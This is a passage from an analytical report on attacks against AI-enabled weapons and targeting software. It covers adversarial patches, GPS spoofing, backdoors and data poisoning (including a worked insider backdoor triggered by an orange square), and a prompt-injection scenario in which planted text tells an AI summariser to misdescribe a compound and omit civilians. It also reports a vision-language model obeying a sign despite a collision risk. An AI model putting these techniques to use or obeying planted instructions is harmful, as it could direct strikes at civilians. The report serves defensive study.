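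A single patch designed for every view is also much weaker than one designed for a particular picture. On 24 simulated pictures, patches designed separately for each picture succeeded every time, even within the printing limits, while a single patch designed for all vehicles and heights succeeded on 10. The lower figure is the relevant one because nobody knows in advance exactly which picture a drone's camera will take.

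### Hiding vehicles from the air

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tested patches pasted into aerial pictures of cars against YOLOv3, an older detector that the researchers had a full copy of. They measured its mean average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. An optimised patch on each roof cut the score from 56% to 6%. But a random pattern of the same size cut it to 20%, so covering part of the roof caused most of the drop. The optimised pattern had a clearer advantage in lowering the detector's confidence, which it reduced by 73% on average, compared with 29% for the random one.

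For real cars, Woo and Lee repeat older results from Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They fixed printed patches to three cars, or laid them on the ground alongside, and filmed from about 40 metres up a building and from a drone at about 60 metres. The detector's average confidence fell by 25% to 80%, depending on the car, the light and the position of the patch. Strips on the ground worked best in computer tests but did worse than roof patches outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest this was because small errors in placement and viewing angle spoil a pattern that depends on its position relative to the car.

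Lowering a car's confidence score hides the car only if the score drops below the drone's minimum. With a minimum of 0.5, a car that normally scores 0.9 would have to lose more than 44% of its score. Only some of the patches lowered scores that much on average.

Shrestha and colleagues ran a stricter test, comparing each result with that of a plain design of the same size. In 2,534 simulated cases, their patch beat the plain design by at most 2.6 percentage points against any of four object detectors. It did better against some models that label each pixel of an image, but its advantage was 60 points on one and less than 2 on another. For one such model, with the camera looking almost straight down, the patch's success rate fell from 69% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 4% at 50 to 63 metres. The rate fell to zero when the camera was tilted more than 60 degrees from vertical.

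They then stuck the printed patch on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them with and without it. The patch never worked in 21 pairs of photographs taken at distances that matched the simulated heights. The simulation had predicted a success rate of 12.1%, but even 21 independent trials with no successes would be consistent with a true rate of up to 13.3%, because (1 − 0.133)<sup>21</sup> is about 0.05. The photographs came from only seven poses, so they carry less information than 21 independent trials would. The test therefore can't distinguish a patch that fails in the real world from one that works about one time in eight.

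Height would matter most for the example drone. It chooses a target while circling, probably well above 60 metres, where a patch of this size would appear as a few blurred pixels. The patch would become effective only during the dive, when it might still make the tracking program lose the truck.

### Radar pictures

Printed patterns have little effect on radar images, so researchers use metal instead. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along a flight path into a picture of the ground, and works at night and through cloud. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulated corner reflectors, which are sets of three metal plates that send radar waves back towards their source, on and around military vehicles. A search program chose each reflector's position and orientation without knowing the radar's viewing direction.

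Four reflectors made the model give a wrong label 69.1% of the time. Four randomly placed reflectors that also covered every direction did so only 7.4% of the time, so the effect came from the arrangement and not just from adding bright spots. Eight well-placed reflectors raised the rate to 82.2%. If the attacker knew the exact viewing angle, a single reflector was enough in up to 99.2% of cases.

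All of this was simulated, and Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on radar recognition. The simulation left out radar shadows and echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors. The reflectors also have to stay in the right place relative to the vehicle, so the method suits a parked launcher better than a moving lorry.

### Misleading a drone that follows its target

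An attacker can also deceive the tracking program that guides a weapon to its chosen target. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) did this in *FlyTrap* to camera drones that follow a person. Such a drone draws a box around the person and keeps its distance by keeping the box the same size. The researchers printed an umbrella with a pattern that made the tracking program shrink the box to a small part of the fabric. The drone reacted as if the person had moved away and flew closer. If the box shrinks to half its height, the drone has to halve its distance to return the box to its original size.

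They tested three commercial drones without access to their software, flying each one ten times. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away. It came within 9 metres, close enough for a net gun, on six flights and within 6 metres on three, but never crashed. The other two drones, which are lighter and normally follow at about two metres, hit the umbrella on six and eight flights.

Only one of the umbrella designs fooled the commercial drones. The others worked only on the open models for which the team had designed them. The paper also reports success rates of 100% for pulling a drone within 9 metres, but in those tests a person carried the drone on foot and moved it as the tracking program directed. The ten-flight results are fewer but better evidence of what happens in the air.

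These drones were consumer products, and the attack drew them towards the person with the umbrella. A weapon that did the same would hit the attacker. The attack is still relevant to weapons because it shows that a tracking program can stay confidently locked on the wrong thing, so an operator who sees a steady lock has little reason to suspect a problem.

### Signs that give orders

Some newer drones use vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text and can answer questions about a scene. Because they can read, a written sign may influence them in the same way as an instruction from the operator. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, searched for signs that would produce a chosen wrong decision. Their targeted formula is:

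maximise the number of pictures *i* for which *f*(*q*, *g*(*x<sub>i</sub>*, *s*)) = *t<sub>i</sub>*

Here *q* is the operator's instruction, *x<sub>i</sub>* is one of several pictures of the scene, and *s* is the wording and appearance of the sign. The function *g* adds the sign to the picture, *f* is the model, and *t<sub>i</sub>* is the answer the attacker wants. A language model proposed phrases and learnt from its failures, and a second search then adjusted the colours.

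In one test, a simulated drone had to find a Santa Cruz police car. The researchers put the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car, and the drone's AI model identified it as the police car. Signs of this kind succeeded in 92% of pictures with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and in 92.5% with InternVL2.5, a smaller model with public weights. On pictures the researchers had not used to design the sign, the rates were 91% for GPT-4o and 66.5% for InternVL2.5. Without a sign, GPT-4o never made the mistake and InternVL2.5 made it about 15% of the time.

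In another test, a drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs. It always chose the clear roof until the researchers added a sign reading "Safe to land" to the one covered in debris. With the sign in place, the drone flew to the debris-covered roof in 92% of simulated runs. The sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. On the separate set of landing pictures, a poorly chosen phrase in the best colours worked 6% of the time, a good phrase in plain colours 26%, and a good phrase in the best colours 73%.

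The drone tests were all simulated, but the team also tested printed signs with a small robot car that had another vehicle in its way. When GPT-4o controlled the car, it chose to drive on in 88% to 93% of cases with a sign, compared with 4% without one. In one case, the model's output mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision but still ordered the car to proceed because of the sign's instruction.

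The attacker in these tests knew the model's instructions, and both models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current model would obey a sign. The attack does not apply to a simple detector like the example drone's, which cannot follow written orders. It matters more for drones that accept a spoken or written description of their target, since anyone who learns the description can write it on something else.

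### Why hiding is easier than impersonating

An army may want to hide its own radar truck, or it may want an enemy drone to attack a particular bystander. Hiding the truck is easier, because any error that stops the drone accepting it as a target is enough. Suppose the drone accepts only targets that score at least 0.90. It will reject a truck that scores 0.93 if that score falls by slightly more than 0.03, whatever the model then labels the truck. A bystander's lorry that scores 0.05 has to gain 0.85 in the specific class the drone is looking for. These differences in score are only a rough guide to the effort each attack takes.

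Impersonating a target is also harder in practice than hiding one. People can take their time covering their own truck and test the result from above. To make a bystander's vehicle pass for a target, an attacker has to get a patch onto it, keep the patch in view, and hope that the vehicle is inside the permitted box at the right time and that the drone doesn't find a better match first.

The experiments reflect this difference. Those on aerial detection and radar tried to make the model miss a vehicle or give it any wrong label, and even then the results of physical tests were mixed. The best evidence that an attacker could turn a chosen bystander into a target is the police car test in the study by Burbano and colleagues, but that test was simulated and depended on a model that could read. None of the experiments used a military weapon, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has also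 noted the lack of evidence from the field.

A bystander can also look more like a target by accident. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, one model often missed much of the plain body of a box truck. Adding a grey square to the roof made the model recognise more of the truck in 96% of cases. A tarpaulin or solar panel might have the same effect on a civilian truck.

An attacker can also make a drone strike the wrong place by building a convincing decoy, which requires no mathematics and no copy of the model. A dummy radar truck in an empty field would waste a weapon, and placing it beside a clinic could get people killed even though the drone hits exactly what it recognised. Smith and Ingram similarly say that computer intrusion is often more practical than a mathematical attack on a model, provided the attacker can get access.

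### Why more frames may not help

Checking an object in several frames before acting protects a weapon against occasional errors, but not against a patch that works in every frame. Suppose the drone must label an object "radar truck" in five frames in a row, and its model gives that label to a certain kind of lorry by mistake in 10% of frames. If the errors are independent, the chance of five in a row is 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or 1 in 100,000. But if the lorry carries such a patch, all five labels will be wrong.

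A less reliable patch would still remove most of this protection. If it worked in 69% of frames, independently, it would succeed in five frames in a row in about 16% of attempts, roughly 16,000 times as often as chance errors would. Even without an attacker, frames taken a fraction of a second apart are far from independent, because they show the same lorry in the same light from nearly the same angle.

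The software can also check whether an object behaves consistently over time. Xie and colleagues tested their umbrella against PercepGuard, a program that examines how the tracking box has moved over the last ten frames. PercepGuard flagged 61% of attacks with the original pattern, but only 3% after they redesigned the pattern to make the box move more like a pedestrian. Because the roof patches failed at steep angles, a second look from a very different direction would probably help more than many frames from the same one, but a drone can't get that view once it has begun its dive.

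### False positions

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. These signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so tiny changes in timing can move the calculated position a long way.

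Suppose a spoofer makes the example drone calculate a position five kilometres north of its real one. The area it searches will then be shifted five kilometres south, so half of it will lie outside the approved box. The drone uses the same false position to locate each object it finds, so a lorry outside the box can pass the location check. The attacker controls roughly where the drone looks, but not which object it picks there.

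In June 2012, a University of Texas at Austin team led by Todd Humphreys spoofed a small civilian helicopter drone at White Sands in New Mexico. While the drone hovered, the team transmitted false GPS signals that made it appear to be climbing. The autopilot descended in response, and a safety pilot had to take over to prevent a crash. This is good evidence that someone outside a drone can steer it through its navigation receiver. However, the drone relied on civilian GPS, which at that time gave receivers no way to check who had sent a signal, and making a hovering aircraft descend is simpler than guiding a fast one to a chosen place.

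Iran claims to have carried out a much harder attack six months earlier, on an American stealth surveillance drone, the RQ-170 Sentinel. It displayed the drone, which looked largely intact, in December 2011. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the drone's communications and then fed it false GPS positions, so that it landed in Iran while its autopilot was heading for its base in Afghanistan. American officials acknowledged the loss but blamed a malfunction.

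The display proves that Iran had the aircraft but not how it came down. Military receivers can use encrypted GPS signals, which an enemy can't generate without the key, and a drone of this type would normally have motion sensors that give a second position estimate. The engineer's account is more plausible if jamming made the receiver fall back on the open civilian signal. Neither government has published flight data that would settle the question, so the case is weak evidence that anyone can capture a military drone by spoofing.

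### How far several sensors help

In *Swords and Shields*, Kallenborn hopes that military systems would use several sensors to defeat simple tricks such as stickers on a road sign, but warns that interference would still be possible and could, at the extreme, cause autonomous weapons to fire on friendly forces. How much the extra sensors help depends on how the weapon combines their data, a process known as sensor fusion.

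Suppose an attacker can fool a drone's camera 30% of the time and its radar 10% of the time, independently. These rates apply both to hiding a military radar truck and to disguising a civilian lorry as one. If the drone attacks only when both sensors report a radar truck, the disguise works 3% of the time, but the attacker can hide a real radar truck by fooling either sensor, which works 37% of the time. If the drone attacks when either sensor reports a radar truck, the disguise works 37% of the time and hiding works 3% of the time. An army that worries most about hitting bystanders should require both sensors to agree and accept that it will miss more targets.

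The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the sensors fail independently. A full-size metal dummy with a heater inside can mislead a camera, a radar and a heat sensor together. In 2021, Cao and colleagues showed that a specially shaped obstacle could escape detection by both the camera and the laser scanner of a self-driving system. An attacker might also blind one sensor and deceive the other. Fog or smoke could also blind the camera, so designers have to decide whether the drone should then abort or continue with its remaining sensors.

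For navigation, the example drone could compare its satellite position with its motion sensors and stored terrain images. The motion sensors can reveal a sudden jump in the satellite position, but their estimate drifts, so most systems keep correcting it from the satellite signal. A spoofer can exploit that correction by moving the false position slowly. If the drone tolerates a disagreement of half a metre per second, the error could reach 300 metres in ten minutes without an alarm. Position estimates from terrain images don't drift this way, but the images help less over snow, open water or uniform fields.

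Extra sensors also add weight and cost, and an army that buys cheap drones by the hundred thousand may prefer more drones to better-protected ones. Kallenborn expects unreliable autonomous weapons to favour the defending side, which can more easily alter the terrain where the weapons operate. Defenders have time to set up dummies, reflectors and transmitters, while an attacking drone may have only a few seconds to distinguish each decoy from a real target.

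## Corrupted training data, hidden backdoors and suppliers

An attacker can also compromise a weapon before the army receives it. People collect and label pictures for the example drone's model, train the model and load it onto the drone. Any of them could make the model misread certain objects. The army would then test and approve the faulty model, so a later check for altered files would find no changes.

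*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, treats data poisoning and model poisoning as separate attacks. In data poisoning, the attacker plants or alters training data so that the finished model behaves as they wish. In model poisoning, they change the model itself, for example by editing its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Either method can create a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

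### How a backdoor gets into the drone

Suppose a company labels 10,000 training pictures for the drone, and one employee works for the enemy. The employee plants among them 300 pictures of ordinary lorries with a plain orange square on the roof and labels these "radar truck".

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors across all the pictures. At first the model classifies the planted pictures as ordinary lorries, which counts as an error. Every planted picture contains the orange square, which appears in no other picture, so training can remove these errors by making the model respond strongly to the square. This hardly affects how the model classifies pictures without the square.

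The army then tests the model on 2,000 pictures it set aside. If none of them contains an orange square, the model scores as well as one without a backdoor. If one does, the extra mistake lowers the accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, which nobody would notice. A bigger test of the same kind would help little, because the attacker chose a trigger that ordinary pictures rarely contain.

Months later, somebody spreads an orange tarpaulin over a lorry inside the drone's permitted area. The model gives the lorry a score of 0.97 for "radar truck". The location and time are also right, so the drone accepts it as a target. If the drone ranks targets by score, the lorry may rank above the real radar trucks.

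The employee could instead label marked radar trucks as "lorry", so that the enemy could protect its radar trucks by putting orange squares on them. Without a backdoor, making a model mistake a bystander's lorry for a radar truck is much harder than hiding a real radar truck from it. A backdoor removes much of that difference, because the attacker trains the model to give the chosen label. The marking can also be simpler than the printed patches that researchers designed to fool models without backdoors. A large plain shape is easier to detect from high up, if the planted pictures show it from similar heights and angles.

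Wrong labels leave evidence. If a reviewer checks 100 of the 10,000 pictures at random, the chance of including at least one planted picture is about 95%. With only 30 planted pictures, it falls to about 26%. The reviewer might also mistake a planted label for an honest error. In a clean-label attack, every label is correct. The attacker might add the square only to pictures of real radar trucks, so that the model learns to treat the square as a strong sign of a radar truck.

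Training data can be poisoned without a hidden trigger. A labeller could mark every picture of one civilian lorry model as a radar truck, and the drone would then identify all lorries of that model as radar trucks. An independent test would probably reveal this, but a test set from the same labelling company might contain the same wrong labels.

### The two conditions for a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model and checks its accuracy on delivery. A successful backdoor has to meet two conditions, which can be written in slightly simplified form as:

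1. *A*(*f<sub>b</sub>*, *D*) ≥ *a*
2. *f<sub>b</sub>*(*x*) = *t* for every picture *x* with *P*(*x*) = 1

Here *f<sub>b</sub>* is the backdoored model, *D* is the customer's set of test pictures, *A* is the share of them that the model labels correctly, and *a* is the accuracy the customer demands. *P*(*x*) is 1 if picture *x* contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker chooses the label *t*, which differs from the one an honestly trained model would give.

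For the example drone, the first condition means the model still accepts 95% of radar trucks and only 1% of unmarked lorries. The second means it accepts a lorry with an orange square. A model can meet both conditions because they apply to different pictures. In practice, an attacker needs only a trigger that works most of the time.

Gu and colleagues tested the idea on a model that finds American road signs and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They added a small yellow square to training pictures of stop signs and labelled those pictures "speed limit". The resulting model classified 89.3% of ordinary signs correctly, compared with 90.0% for a model trained on unaltered data, but it misclassified 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. When the trigger was a picture of a bomb or a flower instead of a square, the attack worked 94.2% and 93.7% of the time, respectively.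 They also stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The average accuracy hid a drop on ordinary speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow-square backdoor and to 76.3% with the bomb backdoor. A customer who checked each class of sign separately might have become suspicious.

Part of the effect survived retraining. When Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored model on clean pictures of Swedish signs, it correctly identified 74.9% of unmarked signs but only 61.6% of marked ones. An army that adapts a public model to its own targets could inherit a backdoor from it. However, the test measured lost accuracy, so it doesn't show that an attacker could still choose which wrong label the model gives after retraining.

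These results are old, but they come from a model that, like the drone's, finds and labels objects in camera images. Most newer results concern language models.

### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make models with huge training sets very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained the models on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

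Training on 250 poisoned documents taught models of every size to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack did not work with 100 documents.

Smaller experiments produced more specific effects than gibberish. One trigger made a model switch from English to German, and another made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

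These experiments do not show how many poisoned pictures it would take to backdoor a drone. A target recognition model learns from labelled pictures, usually far fewer than the documents used to train a language model, and its trigger has to work in different light and from different heights. In a test on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues reported success when 10% of the training pictures were poisoned, a far larger share than in the language model experiments. The finding that extra clean data gives little protection applies more directly to headquarters software built on language models. It might also hold for target recognition, but that would need its own test.

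### Whether testers can find a backdoor

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors can't be found by any practical test. Its first result covers any model that classifies inputs, if the tester can only submit inputs and see the answers. The attacker builds in a check for a digital signature hidden in tiny details of the input. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer. A tester without the secret key can't produce a valid signature, so they can't find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original.

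The second result covers testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the normal training method but rigs the random numbers used to start it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that nobody could detect this in two simple kinds of model, one a network with a single hidden layer. Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time.

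Only the first proof covers the many-layered networks that usually recognise objects in pictures, and an army that can inspect such a network's weights might notice the part that checks signatures. Distance, weather and the drone's camera would also probably alter the exact pixel values that hold a signature. This kind of backdoor would therefore suit an intruder who can alter pictures inside the drone's computer better than someone who can only change what the camera sees, for example with a tarpaulin.

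An attacker who works only through poisoned labels can't get the same protection, because the model has to learn the rule for its trigger from examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a defender with the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the rule. The proof doesn't depend on the type of model, though the experiments used four language models. It doesn't cover attackers who rig the random numbers or edit the weights directly.

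The defender still has to get those examples. Kaneko expects them to come from red teams or from investigations after an incident. In the drone example, the incident could be a strike on the wrong lorry. Investigators might then work out that orange squares were the cause, but the proof provides no way to discover this beforehand.

The largest public effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency announced in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main methods the programme's teams settled on. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when testers have similar clean and backdoored models for comparison, but it is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards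 from the model to find an input pattern that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

Both methods can raise false alarms because clean models also learn shortcuts. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can mistake this for a planted trigger. Suppose an army screens 100 models, and one has a backdoor. A detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones would flag about ten clean models on average, so only about one in twelve flagged models would have a backdoor. An attacker could also exploit an accidental shortcut, so a false alarm may still reveal a real weakness.

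Detection can also fail when a backdoor works only some of the time. In one TrojAI round, the four best teams' detectors perfectly separated clean language models from backdoored ones. The evaluators then tried them on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, and in the worst case a detector did little better than guessing. Twelve models are a small sample, and in an earlier round weaker backdoors made most detectors only slightly less accurate. Still, Reese and colleagues note that an unreliable trigger can be enough for an attacker with many chances to use it. An enemy facing hundreds of identical drones would be in that position.

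TrojAI began with image models, so its results are more relevant to target recognition than those of Souly and colleagues. But a method that worked on one kind of model often failed on another, and many detectors were too closely fitted to the models they were developed on, so an army would have to test any detector on models like its own. Even if the army found a backdoor, it couldn't be sure of removing it. The programme weakened backdoors in some models but concluded that removing them completely without harming normal performance remains an unsolved problem.

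### Hidden objectives

A backdoor in the drone's model links a marking to a label. An attacker might try to give a more capable AI system a hidden objective that guides its behaviour in many situations. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "tampering" to mean interference with a system's development, including both backdoors and hidden objectives.

Researchers have trained AI systems to pursue simple hidden objectives, but according to Bengio and colleagues, nobody has established whether tampering is feasible in practice. Some researchers argue that more capable systems will be able to carry out more sophisticated hidden behaviour, which attackers will be able to make hard to detect. They also worry that one person or a small group could gain covert influence over very capable models. Others believe security measures will be enough to protect AI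 systems from tampering.

The disagreement depends partly on whether developers can keep attackers out of the training process and whether testers would catch an attacker who got in. The TrojAI results are evidence against relying on detection alone, particularly for large language models, though they concern triggers rather than broad objectives. There is no comparable evidence on how well developers protect training from a determined insider.

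In weapons, hidden objectives matter most where a general-purpose model plans missions or ranks targets. Such an objective might favour certain targets without any visible trigger, and each choice could look reasonable by itself. The example drone's detector only labels patches of a picture, so it has little capacity for a hidden objective.

### More people with access to the model

Few armies build everything themselves. Many developers start from a civilian model that someone else has trained and adapt it with their own pictures. This saves money, but the army may know little about how the model was originally trained. Reese and colleagues say no single organisation can realistically check all the public data and ready-made models it relies on.

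An army can inspect a model with public weights, run it without contacting the supplier and keep the same version for years. But an enemy can study the same model, plant a backdoor in a copy and publish the copy under a similar name. Fewer outsiders can do this with a closed model, but the army depends more on the supplier's honesty and may be unable to examine the weights.

Outside labelling gives people who never touch the weapon access to its training data. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get data for the later stages of training from outside contractors, and that an attacker might infiltrate the contractors' staff. They add that researchers have done less work on whether this is feasible than on whether attackers can poison public web pages.

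The enemy can also supply some of the training data. Kiribuchi and colleagues assume in their guide that developers keep retraining models on data from operations. For a drone, that means pictures of the battlefield, where the enemy can place decoys. If labellers mistake a dummy radar truck for a real one, its picture enters the next training set with the wrong label. The enemy can do this without access to any computer, but can't be sure which pictures the developers will use or how they will label them.

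Each remote update carries the same risk as the original delivery. A digital signature doesn't help if an insider poisoned the model before the supplier signed it. The army could compare the old and new versions on its test pictures, but this would probably miss any backdoor that the first accuracy test missed.

A supplier that can install a new model without the army's approval doesn't need a hidden trigger to change what the weapon attacks. In 2026, the question of who may change a model after delivery came before two American courts in a dispute over a language model.

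### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using a government version, Claude Gov. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded that the company allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. One reason it gave was that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably.

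On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. Formal designations under two laws followed in early March, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

The government argued that the military can't depend on a supplier that might withdraw or limit its model. In April, the acting attorney general said the military needs "full access" to models inside its sensitive systems, as MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports. In court in May, the government said the company might "pull the plug at any time", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). After the August ruling, the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, also argued that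 a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

Anthropic replied that it could not interfere with the Pentagon's copy of the model and that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety. Its lawyer told the appeals court that a government unhappy with the model could just decline to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

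The first final ruling was in Anthropic's favour. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, found it undisputed that Anthropic has no access to its models once they are running in national security systems. Its usage policy for the Pentagon is a contractual limit that it can't enforce by technical means. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores the risk of users' requests, but the company can't see those scores and the monitor can't change the model's behaviour. The government had first relied on the claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access, but it later backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

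The judge, Rita Lin, found no reasonable basis to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and gone beyond the law it relied on. That law defines a supply chain risk as a risk that an adversary will carry out sabotage or subversion.

On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, even without bad intent. The judges pointed to restrictions that had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk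 Designation* quotes their concern that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

The two courts applied different laws and looked at different stages of a model's development and use. A company may be unable to alter a running model but still have shaped its behaviour through training before delivery. The rulings are harder to reconcile on whether Anthropic could use training to enforce its contract. The appeals court said that it could, while the California order describes the Pentagon's limits as contractual only. In the California case, the government repeatedly cited an incident in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.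 That agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. It argued in its petition that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

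The appeals court was mainly concerned about availability, because a model that refuses a task leaves the military without a tool it expected to have. A backdoor that redirects a weapon violates integrity, and neither court found that Anthropic had planted one. A promise to allow all lawful uses would settle the dispute over refusals, but it would not help the Pentagon find a backdoor in any supplier's model.

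## Targeting support software and the people who approve strikes

A false target that passes every technical check may still need a person's approval. Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets, even when software proposes them, according to Defense One (2026). How much this protects against hacking depends on where the person gets their information. With targeting support software, much of that information comes from the same system that proposed the target.

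### From data feeds to a strike order

The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Such sources can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. AI models search the images and put a yellow box around each possible target. When a user selects one, the software uses time, distance and fuel to compare the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program.

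Language models do some of the text processing, and one tool lets users analyse documents they upload. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can ask the system for lists of targets of a certain type, such as radar stations, ranked by importance. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Targeting support software saves a lot of labour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. Maven's founding director said staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. But people who handle data by hand sometimes notice when something looks odd, and a cell of 20 has fewer chances to do so.

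### Where false data could enter

Suppose a headquarters uses software like Maven to look for the same radar trucks as the example drone. False data could enter through a source feed, for instance if a drone films a dummy truck or reports a spoofed position. It could also enter through the target database, which records what each known site is. A language model could introduce it while summarising reports. An intruder could also change only what appears on the operator's screen. Pentagon testers who took over operators' terminals might have been able to do this.

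As with a drone's sensors, merging many feeds protects against one bad source only if the others are independent of it. If two sources take a site's description from the same database, an error in the database will appear in both, and the reviewer will see two sources that agree. Maven can also take in objects detected by an outside AI system and pass them to a language model for analysis, so the outside system's errors become part of the evidence the language model analyzes.

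People have been better than Maven at recognising objects, at least in the past. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The models have probably improved since then, but errors like these are why a reviewer should look at the picture as well as Maven's label.

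### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it cannot always tell them apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text in the material so that the model follows it as an instruction. The misleading road signs and roof signs in the drone experiments worked similarly, except that the text reached the model through a camera.

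Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise forty reports about a walled compound. One is a document from a captured phone, to which the enemy has added an instruction for any AI system to describe the compound as a command post and leave out references to civilians. If the model follows it, the summary will be wrong even though the other thirty-nine reports are accurate. An ordinary false report is less dangerous because the analyst can compare it with the others, whereas this one also changes how the model summarises the others. A reviewer who reads only the summary will not see the added instruction.

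Intelligence work is unusually exposed to prompt injection because armies deliberately collect so much text written by their enemies, including intercepted messages, captured files and social media posts. An enemy can plant instructions in this text without access to the headquarters network, but has to guess which documents the army will collect and how its model will react. There is no public case of prompt injection changing a military target, and the Pentagon hasn't published how well Maven's language tools resist it.

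The harm also depends on what the model is allowed to do. If it only writes summaries, a careful analyst can find the problem by checking the original reports. If it can also edit target records, the false description may stay in the database after people have forgotten the summary. A model that can alter log files might remove the evidence of the change.

### The memo on the Army's new command network

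The software that carries this information between units can have more ordinary weaknesses. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a US Army prototype that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The weapons company Anduril won a $100 million contract to build it with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, told the Army in an internal memo to treat it as "very high risk".

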